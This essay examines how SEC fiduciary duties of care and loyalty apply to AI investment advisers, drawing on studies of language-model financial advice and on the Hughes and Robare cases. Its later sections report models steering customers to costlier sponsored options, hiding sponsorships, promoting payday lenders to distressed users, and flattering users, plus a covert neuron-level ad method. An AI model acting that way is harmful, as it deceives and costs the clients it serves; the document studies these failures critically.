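Once an adviser understands a client's objectives, it must reasonably believe that its advice is in her best interest. The SEC requires only that the adviser had good grounds for the advice at the time, even if the advice turns out badly. Those grounds are less obvious with an AI adviser, because perhaps nobody at the firm worked out the recommendation.

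### The same product for different clients

Under the 2019 Interpretation, an adviser considers whether a client is able and willing to bear an investment's risks and whether the potential benefits may justify them. The SEC judges the advice in the context of the portfolio the adviser manages for the client, so the same product can be right or wrong for her depending on what else she owns.

The SEC's first example is advising a cautious retail client on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Suppose the client holds $200,000 of long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A derivative that gains when rates rise would offset part of that loss, so it could be in her best interest. If she owned no bonds, the same contract would be a bet on interest rates and probably not in her best interest. Similarly, it might be in her best interest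 to buy a security with her own money but not with borrowed money. For a fund or another sophisticated client with the right tolerance for risk, the SEC accepts that speculative derivatives and borrowing may be appropriate.

Leveraged exchange-traded funds are harder to explain to a client, because a fund that doubles an index's *daily* return doesn't double its return over a year. If the index falls 10% one day and rises 11.1% the next, it is back where it started. The fund falls 20% and then rises 22.2%, which turns $100 into $97.78. After ten such pairs of days, the index is unchanged and the fund has lost 20%. The SEC describes these funds as short-term trading tools for sophisticated investors, and says they may not suit a retail client unless the adviser has identified a specific short-term trading objective for that client.

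To meet this standard, a firm's chatbot has to account for the rest of the client's portfolio, not just match each product's risk label to the client. Matching by label alone would rule out the derivative that protects the bondholder, because it would be labeled "high risk."

### Investigating the product

The adviser must also investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, so it can't simply repeat what a fund's promoters say. The SEC cites its case against Larry Grossman, a principal of a registered advisory firm, whom it held liable in 2016 for recommending offshore private funds to clients.

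A language model can describe a fund fluently from text that is two years out of date, or make the fund up. The British consumer organization Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five AI tools in 2026. Its experts scored the tools' accuracy from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Google's Gemini. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that didn't exist. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

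Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said that it got different results with ChatGPT's search tool switched on. Both replies have some merit as defenses of the products in general. They would help an advisory firm much less, because it owes a duty of care to each client, including a client who is told about the nonexistent savings account.

Models can also base their advice on a client's mistake. In an earlier test, Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free account. The allowance was only £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the error. An adviser may generally rely on what a client says about her finances, but should know the legal limit on a tax-free account.

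These errors are among the easier ones for a firm to fix. The firm can have its chatbot take fees, rates and tax limits from a database that is kept current, and recommend only products that staff have investigated, much as they would have before language models existed. But the database doesn't show which of those products a particular client should buy.

### Weighing cost

The SEC expects an adviser to weigh cost along with many other factors, including an investment's risks, liquidity, time horizon and cost of exit. It gives the example of a private equity fund, which buys companies that don't trade on a stock exchange. Such a fund charges more than one that holds listed shares, and investors find it much harder to withdraw their money. An adviser could still recommend it to an experienced client with a high tolerance for risk, if that kind of investment suited her portfolio as a whole.

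However, an adviser who recommends a more expensive fund needs a reason for the extra cost. At 5% a year, $100,000 grows to about $265,000 in 20 years. An extra annual fee of half a percentage point reduces that to about $241,000, so the more expensive fund should offer the client something worth roughly $24,000. A chatbot that recommends the fund because it is "actively managed by an experienced team" hasn't identified such a benefit.

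The same duty covers advice about the type of account, including whether to move retirement savings from an employer's plan to an account the adviser manages. The adviser should consider every type of account it offers and tell the client if none is in her best interest. A firm that builds a chatbot to help people open accounts must therefore let it advise some of them against opening one.

### Best execution and monitoring

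An adviser that chooses the broker for a client's trades must seek best execution, meaning the most favorable total cost or proceeds in the circumstances. The broker with the lowest commission may not provide this. Suppose a client is selling 1,000 shares. One broker charges no commission and gets $49.95 a share, while another charges $5 and gets $49.99. The client would receive $49,950 through the first and $49,985 through the second, $35 more.

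The SEC expects advisers to review the quality of their trades "periodically and systematically". Two commenters asked it in 2018 to prescribe how, and it declined. If a customer connects an AI agent to her existing brokerage account, she has chosen the broker herself, so the firm behind the agent would normally not owe her this particular duty, even if it were her adviser.

Best execution concerns how well the adviser carries out a trade. The duty to give advice in the client's best interest covers whether the trade was worth making. An agent could get an excellent price every time and still trade far too much. If it replaced everything in a $50,000 account once a week, and the gap between buying and selling prices cost 0.05% each time, the client would lose $1,300 a year even without commissions.

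In *Capital Gains*, the Supreme Court quoted a description of advisers' basic function as providing "competent, unbiased, and continuous advice". How continuous the advice must be depends on the relationship. The SEC expects relatively extensive monitoring from an adviser who charges a yearly percentage of the portfolio. Monitoring covers all the personal advice the adviser has given, including the choice of account. For example, a client who pays a single fee for advice and unlimited trades may be in the wrong account if she rarely trades.

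Software can check every account daily at little cost, but a language model does nothing until someone prompts it, and even then it may not do the right thing. In lifetime simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 let portfolios drift with the market. If a client agrees to hold 60% in stocks and starts with $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, a 50% gain in stocks while bonds stay flat raises her stock share to 69%. They queried the model for each simulated year with no memory of its previous answers, which may explain part of the drift. But a more structured prompt, which listed the person's holdings and told the model to act in their best interest, didn't produce more active rebalancing. A firm would do better to write rebalancing into ordinary code, as robo-advisers have done for years.

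### What a model's recommendation depends on

In *One Size Fits None* (April 2026), Jillian Ross and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined whether models use a client's whole profile or only a small part of it. They generated 1,000 synthetic clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, dependents, risk tolerance, investment experience, time horizon and other characteristics. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each characteristic into slices and draws evenly from all of them. Age and income were almost unrelated among the resulting clients, so the researchers could separate their effects.

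Ross and Lo tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4 (Nano, Mini and the full model). Each model received a client's profile and a menu of 20 products, from savings accounts and index funds to gold and cryptocurrency. It had to choose products, assign percentages that added up to 100, and explain its choice. Each model did the task once without tools and once with a required web search.

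To find out what drove the answers, the researchers sorted the products into seven asset classes, such as stocks and cash. For each class, they trained a surrogate, a much simpler statistical model that uses only the client's facts to predict what percentage the language model would choose. If a surrogate predicts well, researchers can inspect it to see which facts it relies on. The surrogate for GPT-4o's stock allocations accounted for 88% of the variation between clients.

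Every fact then gets a share of the surrogate's predictive weight, *s*, and the shares add up to 1. Ross and Lo squared the shares and added them to get a measure of feature concentration (FC), which they adapted from an index that economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market:

FC = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

Suppose one of five facts has a share of 0.88 and the other four have 0.03 each. FC is then 0.7744 + 4 × 0.0009, or about 0.78. If each of the five has a share of 0.20, FC is 5 × 0.04, or 0.20. An FC of 1 would mean that only one fact mattered.

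GPT-4o's stock allocations scored 0.78 because self-reported risk tolerance had 88% of the weight. Across most of the models, risk tolerance had 57% to 88% of the weight, and income had little effect. Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse". GPT-5.4 used the facts more evenly. Risk tolerance still had 55% of the weight in its stock allocations, but the amount it put in cash depended most on the client's liquid assets (money she could access quickly), which are sensible to consider when judging how large a loss she could bear.

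A high concentration of weight on one client fact isn't always a fault. GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts depended mainly on whether the client was saving for education, which had 84% of the weight. That class included a college savings plan, so any competent adviser would start from the same fact.

Even for stocks, advisers should rely partly on risk tolerance. They should defer to a client who refuses all risk, however rich she is, but should disregard a client's eagerness for risk if she needs the money in two years. FC averages over both kinds of client, so we can't tell from it how much of the concentration comes from cases where it does harm. Still, a rule that properly accounted for clients' ability to bear losses seems unlikely to put 88% of the weight on their willingness to bear them.

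Web search spread each client's money over more products, but it also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from one client to the next. For GPT-4o, it reduced FC by 65% for cash and 45% for tax-advantaged accounts. The paper's text gives a 16% increase for stocks, but its appendix shows the share for risk tolerance falling from 88% to 81%, which implies a decrease of about 16%, so the plus sign is probably a mistake. In GPT-5.4 Mini, by contrast, search made stock allocations depend more on risk tolerance, raising its share from 54% to 63%.

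The study has clear limits. The synthetic clients' facts were not correlated the way real clients' facts are, so some of the profiles describe people an adviser would rarely meet. Ross and Lo tested only OpenAI models, which the company has since replaced. They did not give the task to human advisers, who might have shown a similar pattern.

Newer models from other companies share at least part of the problem. Bakshi and colleagues also described 100 households to their seven models at every point on a scale of willingness to take risk, from 0 to 10, changing nothing else. The recommended stock share was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at 10 than at 0, depending on the model. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any household, which is defensible for the reason given above. At 10, the models recommended an average of 85% in stocks to those under 40 and 55% to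 those 60 and over, so the recommendations did not depend on the risk rating alone. Even so, 55% may be far too high for a 60-year-old who needs the money soon.

### How good is the advice?

In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), leading AI models showed substantial knowledge of finance by passing mock versions of the Level III exam, the last of three required for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. Typically 55% to 65% of human candidates pass. The test included essays, which both GPT-4 and a certified human grader marked, and the human was more lenient. But exam questions supply the relevant facts and clients may leave them out, so a model that passes the exam could still recommend a stock fund to someone who needs the money for rent.

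Choukhmane and colleagues provide better evidence in the models' favor, because they used requests written by ordinary people. In their simulations, nearly everyone who followed GPT-5.2's advice invested in stocks, mostly through diversified funds instead of individual shares or cryptocurrency. Almost all had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, while many of the real people surveyed had saved little at any age. The recommended stock share averaged about 65% and declined after age 45. All of this is closer to what economic theory recommends than what the survey respondents were doing. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

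The advice was weaker when it had to respond to events. After a job loss, the advice was to cut spending sharply, even for people with enough savings to avoid it. For retirees, it was to follow fixed withdrawal rules, which left too much money unspent. The simulation left out debt management, insurance and housing, which can matter more to a household than its choice of funds.

A fiduciary's advice isn't judged by whether it improves on what people do by themselves, so a firm can't defend a poor recommendation by pointing out that the client would have done something worse. Such an improvement is still a benefit, especially for people who can't afford an adviser.

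*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with 190 advisers from private banks in Western Europe. Each adviser read descriptions of the same ten fictional wealthy clients and chose one portfolio for each client from seven numbered from safest to riskiest. The advisers' average choice was 3.68. ChatGPT's average was about 0.2 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower when the prompts left out personal details about the human advisers.

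The later, published version of the study covered nine models. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of them chose safer portfolios than human advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. The most cautious setup would turn £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years, against £230,700 for the average human recommendation. The difference in return is about one percentage point a year, and a human adviser's fee of 1% a year would offset almost all of it, leaving the client with £190,300. Some newer models took more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 came close to matching the advisers.

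The researchers treat the models' caution as a drawback because, on their assumptions, the safer portfolios were hardly less volatile in the long run. With a different set of portfolios, caution might have reduced risk more. The average adviser isn't necessarily right either. These advisers held more stocks themselves than their real clients did, and they answered the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, years before the models took part. The results are stronger evidence that models differ from one another than that people give better advice. A firm therefore can't rely on a study of "AI advice" in general to justify using a particular model.

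### Can a firm believe advice it can't explain?

Many lawyers think a firm must understand its model before it can rely on it. Theodore Edwards, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, wrote in Law360 (2026) that firms need a plain-English account of what a model does and what makes it suitable for the job. A stricter version of this view would rule out advice from language models altogether:

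1. An adviser may give advice only if it reasonably believes that the advice is in the client's best interest.
2. A belief about what is best for a particular client is reasonable only if the adviser has reasons that connect her circumstances to the recommendation.
3. A firm that can't explain why its model made a recommendation has no such reasons.
4. No firm can explain why a large language model made a particular recommendation.
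5. Therefore, a firm that passes on a language model's recommendation breaches the duty of care.

The requirement of a reasonable belief comes from the SEC. The claim that firms can't explain a particular recommendation is largely true at present. A surrogate model that describes a pattern across 1,000 clients doesn't give the reason for one client's portfolio.

The model will explain its advice if asked, but the explanation may be a poor guide to what produced the advice. When Ross and Lo required GPT-5.4 to search the web, its portfolios became less specific to each client, yet the other AI models they used as judges generally found its explanations more specific and thorough. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests and found that men were advised to hold a larger share in diversified stock funds. An explanation that mentioned only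 a woman's age, income and goals would leave out a factor that affected her portfolio.

A firm can have reasons for its advice without knowing how the model reached it, contrary to what the argument assumes. Suppose a model recommends Treasury bonds to the client from the previous section, who is 62, has $90,000 to invest and will live on it from age 64. The bonds mature as she needs the money. An employee who knows nothing about the model can justify this advice from the client's file, because the client can't replace the money if she loses it and the bonds will pay out on time. A mathematician can likewise check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. The duty requires good reasons for the advice, whether or not the model used them to reach it.

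This reply works only if a person or a separate program checks the recommendation. That is practical for a planner with a hundred clients. A firm with a million may be able to check automatically for clear mistakes, such as putting next year's rent into stocks, but it will have a harder time judging whether a portfolio that passes is a good one. For much of its advice, it would have to rely on the model's track record.

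A good record can make a belief reasonable. A doctor may trust a blood test without understanding its chemistry, because other people have compared its results with the truth many times. Similarly, an adviser probably does not always need reasons specific to the client. Law360's article supports this view, since Edwards recommends testing, benchmarking and continued monitoring as a basis for relying on a model's output. He also asks for an explanation of what the tool does in general, which a firm can give without tracing how it produced each answer.

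But investment advice is harder to test than blood, because next year's returns depend too much on luck to show whether the advice was good. A firm therefore has to test the advice against expert judgment or against conditions that good advice must satisfy, and experts disagree, as the 190 private bankers did.

A low average error rate can also hide a group of clients for whom the model does badly. Suppose experts review recommendations to 2,000 clients and find 20 unsuitable, an error rate of 1%. Suppose also that 100 of the clients described themselves as aggressive investors but needed their money soon, and that this group received 15 of the 20 unsuitable recommendations. The error rate is then 15% in that group and about 0.3% for everyone else. A firm that knew this couldn't reasonably tell an aggressive investor with a two-year horizon that its advice was 99% reliable. The research on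 risk tolerance gives firms a specific reason to look for errors in this group.

Human advisers are also unreliable at explaining their own reasoning. Baeckström and Matkovskyy found that advisers who held more stocks themselves tended to have clients who held more stocks, though the link was weaker among older and more experienced advisers. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, gave professionals and lay people descriptions of randomly assigned investors. The professionals responded more to the investors' characteristics than the lay people did, but also more to their own risk aversion and income. An adviser is unlikely to record their own stock holdings in a client's file as the reason for a recommendation.

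The SEC looks at whether the adviser understood the client, investigated the product and had a sensible basis for matching the two. It has never asked for a true account of what caused each recommendation, a requirement that much human advice would also fail. A firm should be able to meet the SEC's test with a model.

The comparison doesn't excuse the model's faults, however. One human adviser's caution may offset another's preference for stocks, but a bias in a widely used model affects all its users in the same direction.

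Models are also much easier to test than people. A firm can submit the same client profile a thousand times, changing only the client's age, debts or the date she needs the money, and record how the advice changes. A human adviser would recognize the profile after the first few. Bakshi and colleagues spent only about $98 on their main audit and its checks. A firm that has never run such a test has weak grounds for calling its belief in the model reasonable.

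## The duty of loyalty: conflicts, disclosure and consent

An adviser can have good reasons to recommend a fund and also earn more if the client buys it. The duty of loyalty governs what the adviser must do about that extra income. The duty covers all advice to an existing client.

### From conflict to consent

Suppose a client asks a registered firm's chatbot where to invest $50,000, and two index funds hold nearly the same shares. An outside company's fund charges 0.05% a year, or $25, and the firm's own fund charges 0.60%, or $300. If the chatbot steers her to the firm's fund, she pays $275 more a year. If both funds earn 5% a year before fees, she will have about $13,100 less after 20 years.

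The firm first has to identify the conflict. It earns more when she buys its own fund, so the conflict exists even if the chatbot never recommends that fund. The firm can eliminate the conflict by taking its fund off the menu or by crediting the $300 against her advisory fee. Otherwise it must disclose the conflict fully and fairly and obtain her informed consent.

The SEC considers a disclosure full and fair when it is specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. Telling her only that the firm "has conflicts" would not be enough. The firm could tell her that it earns $300 a year if she buys its own fund and nothing if she buys the other fund, that the other fund holds nearly the same shares for $25, and how often the chatbot recommends each.

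A client may consent implicitly by signing up or keeping her account open after receiving the disclosure. The firm doesn't have to establish that each client understood, but it can't rely on her consent if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that she didn't. A firm that runs a chatbot has more ways to learn of a misunderstanding than one that mails a brochure. If a client types that the firm's option is the cheapest when it isn't, the firm has a record of her mistake.

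When a conflict is too complicated to explain to a retail client, the firm must eliminate it or mitigate it by changing its practices until it can explain what remains and the client can consent to that. The insurer Allianz told the SEC in 2018 that it had never come across a conflict it couldn't disclose, but a language model could easily create one. A firm can disclose that it trained its model partly on revenue, but it probably can't tell a client how that training affected a particular answer, and without knowing that she can't judge what she is accepting.

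Disclosure and consent prevent the conflict itself from being a breach, but the SEC says explicitly that they do not satisfy the duty to act in the client's best interest. The firm in the example has no reason to recommend a fund that costs $275 more for nearly the same shares, so it would breach its duty even if the client had read and accepted the full disclosure. Disclosure is more useful when the firm's fund offers her a real advantage, or when the conflict comes from how the firm charges, as with a percentage fee.

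### Arleen Hughes and her clients

The SEC's view of informed consent goes back to *In the Matter of Arleen W. Hughes* (1948), its decision about a Colorado Springs broker who was also an investment adviser. Hughes had about 175 advisory clients, who almost always followed her recommendations. When they bought a security, she sold it to them herself, either from her own inventory or after buying it for her own account.

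Each client signed a "Memorandum of Agreement" stating that Hughes would normally act as "Principal", meaning as the seller. Hughes argued that she needed to disclose nothing more as long as she dealt fairly. The SEC held that she had to tell clients what she had paid for the security, and also the best price available elsewhere if it was lower than hers. The SEC did not need to show that she had taken advantage of anyone, because a fiduciary must make these disclosures "whether the fiduciary is moved by good or bad intentions".

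The clients' testimony damaged Hughes's defense. One said of the agreement, "I couldn't go into it. It was so long." Another took it for "some legality" that the office had to go through. Several thought they could work out Hughes's cost from the agreement's schedule of charges, but they couldn't, partly because she didn't always follow the schedule. A federal appeals court affirmed the SEC's decision in 1949.

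*Hughes* arose under the antifraud provisions for securities sales, not section 206, but the SEC relies on it for advisers generally. The 1948 opinion is stricter than the 2019 Interpretation in one respect: it required Hughes to make sure, before completing each transaction, that the particular client understood Hughes was selling her own securities. The 2019 text requires only a disclosure designed to put clients in a position to understand the conflict. The 1948 requirement is stricter partly because Hughes was trading with her own clients. In 1948, the SEC read section 206(3) as requiring written disclosure and consent for every such trade. On that reading, a trading agent whose firm sells from its own inventory would have to stop and ask for the client's consent each time.

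Hughes only summarized her agreement briefly when clients signed it, while a chatbot could explain a conflict at the moment it matters.

### Why "may" is not enough

Judge Rogers's opinion in *The Robare Group, Ltd., et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019) concerned a Houston firm that managed about $150 million. Fidelity, which held the accounts of the firm's clients, paid the firm when clients invested in certain funds on Fidelity's platform. The payments ranged from 0.02% to 0.12% of the eligible assets and totaled about $400,000 over eight years, or 2.5% of the firm's revenue.

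For years the firm wrote in its Form ADV that some of its representatives "may receive selling compensation" and that this "may create a conflict of interest". Clients couldn't learn from this that Fidelity was already paying the firm, or for which funds. In late 2011 Fidelity's compliance staff looked for a disclosure of the payments and found none. After Fidelity threatened to stop paying, the firm mentioned the arrangement but wrote that it "may" receive the money, and left out that only some funds qualified. The firm didn't disclose the rates and formula until April 2014.

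Rogers upheld the finding of negligence under section 206(2), although the SEC had not found that the payments influenced the firm's advice or that its two owners meant to deceive anyone. The owners knew about the payments and knew they had to disclose them, and a reasonable adviser with that knowledge would have done so. The SEC didn't have to prove that any client had lost money, and showing that other advisers' disclosures were just as poor would not have been a complete defense. The firm won on a separate charge of willfully omitting facts from its SEC filings, because the SEC had found the same conduct merely negligent.

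The SEC accepts "may" in a disclosure when the conflict doesn't exist yet but could reasonably arise. It objects to the word when the conflict already exists, even if only for some clients or products, and when the word introduces a list of every conceivable conflict. If a firm's tests show that its chatbot picks the firm's own fund 70% of the time when a cheaper one would do equally well, the firm can't write that the chatbot "may" favor its funds.

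### "First" or "not subordinate"

The SEC's 2018 draft required an adviser to "put its client's interest first". A securities industry group objected that this was very different from a duty not to subordinate the client's interest to the adviser's own. In 2019 the SEC adopted the second wording, which it said was closer to earlier descriptions of the duty. It called "first" a plain English version that retail clients might find easier to understand.

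Robert Jackson, the only commissioner to vote against the package, accused the SEC of lowering the standard. His office searched more than half a million adviser brochures for his *Statement on Final Rules Governing Investment Advice* (Jackson, 2019). Among firms that described their fiduciary duty, those that promised to put clients first managed 89% of the assets. Firms that used the "subordinate" wording were more likely to have conflicts of interest. These findings are good evidence of what firms told clients, but weaker evidence of what the law required. The correlation could also arise because firms with more conflicts hire more cautious lawyers to write their brochures.

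InvestmentNews' *Does the SEC's new interpretation of the investment adviser standard diminish it?* (2019) reported that the SEC's investor advocate, Rick Fleming, shared Jackson's concern. Fleming thought the release suggested that advisers could avoid liability for nearly all conflicts by disclosing them. Karen Barr, who led the advisers' trade association, replied that the SEC had used the two phrases interchangeably for years and that they had "the same practical effect".

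SEC chairman Jay Clayton complained of "criticism and misinformation" in a speech that July, according to Mondaq. InvestmentNews' *SEC head defends Reg BI, but only succeeds in igniting more criticism* reported that he had "no qualms" about advisers who said they put clients first. The consumer advocate Barbara Roper answered that the SEC had also dropped the duty to *seek to avoid* conflicts that an adviser could avoid. The SEC maintains that "eliminate or at least expose" means the same thing, but Roper's objection is stronger because a firm that could remove a conflict cheaply may read the final text as permission to disclose it instead. Dalia Blass, then head of the SEC's investment management division, insisted in InvestmentNews' *SEC's Blass rebuts assertion Reg BI is tougher than fiduciary standard* that advisers must mitigate or eliminate conflicts too, but the release requires this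 only when disclosure and consent aren't enough.

The wording matters more for software, because a developer may have to turn it into a number. Suppose a firm trains a model to choose whichever fund gives the highest value of

*C* + *w* × *F*,

where *C* is the client's gain in dollars, *F* is the firm's income and *w* is the weight on that income. Compared with the outside fund, the firm's own fund lowers *C* by $275 and raises *F* by $300. With *w* = 1, the total rises by $25 and the model recommends the firm's fund. A literal reader could say that this treats the two interests equally and so doesn't subordinate the client's. Lowering *w* to 0.1 fixes this case, since −$275 + $30 is negative, but the model would still recommend a fund that cost the client $20 more and earned the firm $300.

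To put the client first, the firm could use *F* only to break ties. The SEC's final text leads to the same result because it also requires advice in the client's best interest at all times. Barr is therefore probably right about the law, but a developer who read only the sentence about subordination could easily misunderstand it.

### Where a conflict enters a model

The phrase "consciously or unconsciously" from *Capital Gains* fits an AI model awkwardly because a court would not recognize either kind of motive in it, but its clients get the same skewed advice they would get from a conflicted human adviser. A workable test is whether the model would have given different advice if the firm had earned the same from each fund it could have recommended.

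The firm's income can affect the advice during training, before any client asks a question. Developers usually refine a model by rewarding certain answers, which makes similar answers more likely. If the firm rewards conversations that end in an investment, the model may learn to play down reasons to wait. If the reward includes revenue, the firm has in effect set *w* above zero, perhaps without noticing.

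Training data can have the same effect even when the reward is neutral. Suppose the firm fine-tunes its model on ten years of transcripts from its best salespeople, who earned commissions on house funds. The model learns to imitate their conflicted advice and will keep doing so even after the firm abolishes the commissions.

The product menu is outside the model and is much easier to inspect. Even a neutral model will recommend a house fund every time if it can choose only among house funds. According to Feng and colleagues, robo-advisers' portfolios often favor funds from the company that runs the service, and revenue-sharing deals can bias recommendations in ways that clients can't see. The SEC brought a case over the cash allocations of Schwab's robo-adviser, which raised a similar problem. Human advisers are hardly a neutral benchmark, though. Feng and colleagues cite Canadian evidence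 that advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, some 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds that adjust to an investor's age, a difference of $750 a year on $50,000.

A company can also sell placement in a model's answers. The simplest method is to add a line to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which users normally don't see. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes a method that an examiner could not detect by reading the system prompt. The researchers identified internal units of a model that affect how readily it recommends particular brands, and found that stronger intervention on those units made the brand more prominent in its answers. Advertisers would bid for the strength of the intervention, and the auction would take account of users' welfare as well as revenue.

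Finally, a firm may design its service to increase how often clients open the app or trade. Some brokers receive payment for order flow, which means that trading firms pay them for sending customers' orders, so they earn more when clients trade more. An assistant tuned for daily use could learn to mention whichever of a client's holdings moved most that morning, which keeps her attention but also tempts her to trade. The conflict exists even though no fund company has paid the firm and each message may be accurate. The SEC addressed conflicts of this sort in a 2023 proposal that it later withdrew.

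### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

The best evidence on paid placement comes from a study of flight bookings rather than investments. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up models as booking assistants for a company that earned commissions from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favor those airlines but did not require it to. When a customer asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored ticket and a similar one that cost little more than half as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial so that any bias a model had toward particular airlines wouldn't affect the results.

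Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The average rates were 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Across all the models, customers whose occupations suggested that they were well off were recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time, compared with 49% for poorer customers. Wealthier customers can more easily afford the higher price, but that doesn't justify recommending that they pay it.

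In another test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and whether it disclosed the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to do so 98% of the time, although it was among the models least likely to recommend the sponsor in the first test. Under *Robare*, an adviser can be liable for not disclosing such payments even if they never changed its advice.

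In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, running each experiment 100 times per model. The ten downloadable models chose the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-4o chose it in 45% of trials, compared with the roughly 70% implied by the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had since changed the model.

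Another test, closer to personal finance, used a system prompt that told the model to promote three payday lenders, which make small, very expensive short-term loans, to a user who described being in financial distress. The ten models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. Maier and colleagues counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, so a warning against such loans would also count. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the error rate below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish a rate that low, but even with a 10% error rate, the models would have promoted a lender in a large majority of trials.

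The researchers also found a simple defense. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the share of sponsored flights fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's. An adviser can't rely on clients to know to ask for such a table, but it could have its chatbot show one before every recommendation. In the $50,000 example, the client would see $25 and $300 side by side.

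Both studies show how models respond to a conflict that the operator created, but they don't show that models favor sponsors without being told to. Developers have also since replaced many of the models. It would be a weak defense for a firm with a fiduciary duty to say that it only suggested a preference and left the decision to the model.

A flawed test could also lead a firm to conclude that its own chatbot is almost free of bias. Maier and colleagues used a second model to classify the replies, and at first gave it too little room to finish its reasoning. It returned blanks, which the software recorded as "unclear", and the sponsored rate appeared to be only 4.7%.

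### Default preferences and flattery

Models' recommendations can also differ for reasons unrelated to payment. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that each model had its own default risk profile. Llama's answers were the most cautious, Gemini's were moderately risky but very consistent, and GPT's were moderately aggressive and varied the most. All the models adjusted their answers when the researchers assigned them an investor's age, wealth or experience, but by different amounts. A firm that switches models may therefore change its clients' portfolios without intending to.

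Models may also prefer investments that have recently gone up. *Conv-FinRe* (2026) measured how closely models' rankings of investments correlated with rankings based on several principles, where random guessing would score 0. GPT-5.2 scored 0.59 against a measure of the investor's overall benefit, 0.56 against recent price momentum and 0.28 against risk. The momentum score suggests that GPT-5.2 favors recent winners, but the benefit and momentum rankings may have overlapped, in which case a model that followed one would score well on both.

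The same study offers some evidence on flattery, the tendency to approve of whatever the user already thinks. XuanYuan3, which its developers had trained further on financial text, matched the experts' principles less well than other models but predicted users' actual choices well. The researchers compare it to a seasoned consultant who respects real investors' preferences, but it may just be recommending what people were going to buy anyway. Matching users' choices is useful if they reflect informed preferences, but it is harmful when a client wants to put $50,000 into the one stock she has heard about.

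Flattery can also be a conflict of interest, because clients who feel understood keep paying. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable, and partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An advisory firm that trained its chatbot on similar ratings would have a financial reason to tell clients their plans were sound. Few clients would recognize this as a conflict unless the firm explained it.

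### A bias that nobody knows about

Suppose the chatbot recommends the 0.60% fund to the client with $50,000 because of a bias that nobody at the firm intended or knows about. It matters whether the law treats the bias as a conflict or as a failure of care. An undisclosed conflict can be a breach even if the advice was good, as in *Robare*, but the firm can cure a conflict by disclosing it and getting the client's consent. The test for a failure of care is whether the firm had a reasonable basis for the advice, and the client's consent can't cure such a failure.

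The bias is arguably a conflict. The Supreme Court included unconscious influences in its description of conflicts, and in *Hughes* the SEC held that good intentions were irrelevant. The client loses $275 a year whether or not the firm knew about the bias. If ignorance were an excuse, firms would also have a reason not to test their models.

However, the advisers in all three leading cases knew about the interest that created the conflict. The publisher in *Capital Gains* knew that it owned the shares, Hughes knew that she was the seller, and Rogers wrote of "known conflicts". "Unconsciously" describes how a known interest may affect an adviser's judgment, and it doesn't obviously extend to an interest the adviser doesn't know about. A firm also can't disclose a fact it doesn't know. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires an agent to disclose material facts that it knows, has reason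 to know or *should* know, which may excuse an honest firm that looked carefully and found nothing.

If a chatbot prefers a fund without the firm's knowledge, the firm's duty to disclose depends on who owns the fund. A firm that owns the fund knows that it earns more when clients buy it, so it has a conflict from the day it offers the fund and must disclose or eliminate that conflict. If reasonable testing would have revealed the chatbot's preference, the firm must also disclose that the conflict affects the advice in this way.

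If the fund belongs to an unrelated company whose name appears more often in the training data, the firm gains nothing from the recommendation and so has no conflict of interest, however bad the advice. But the firm would still struggle to show that it had acted with care. Fund fees are public and a few lines of code could compare them, so the firm could notice that its chatbot is recommending a fund that costs twelve times as much as a near-identical one, even without knowing the cause of the bias.

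Some model biases involve neither a conflict of interest nor a failure of care. A model might put 68% of a client's money in stocks when 62% would have suited her slightly better. If no reasonable test would have found the error and the firm didn't benefit from it, the firm wasn't negligent and the client bears the loss, as she would if a careful human adviser had made the same mistake. One could argue that the firm should pay anyway, because it profits from using the model on a million clients and is best placed to find the error, but Congress would have to create that kind of liability without fault.

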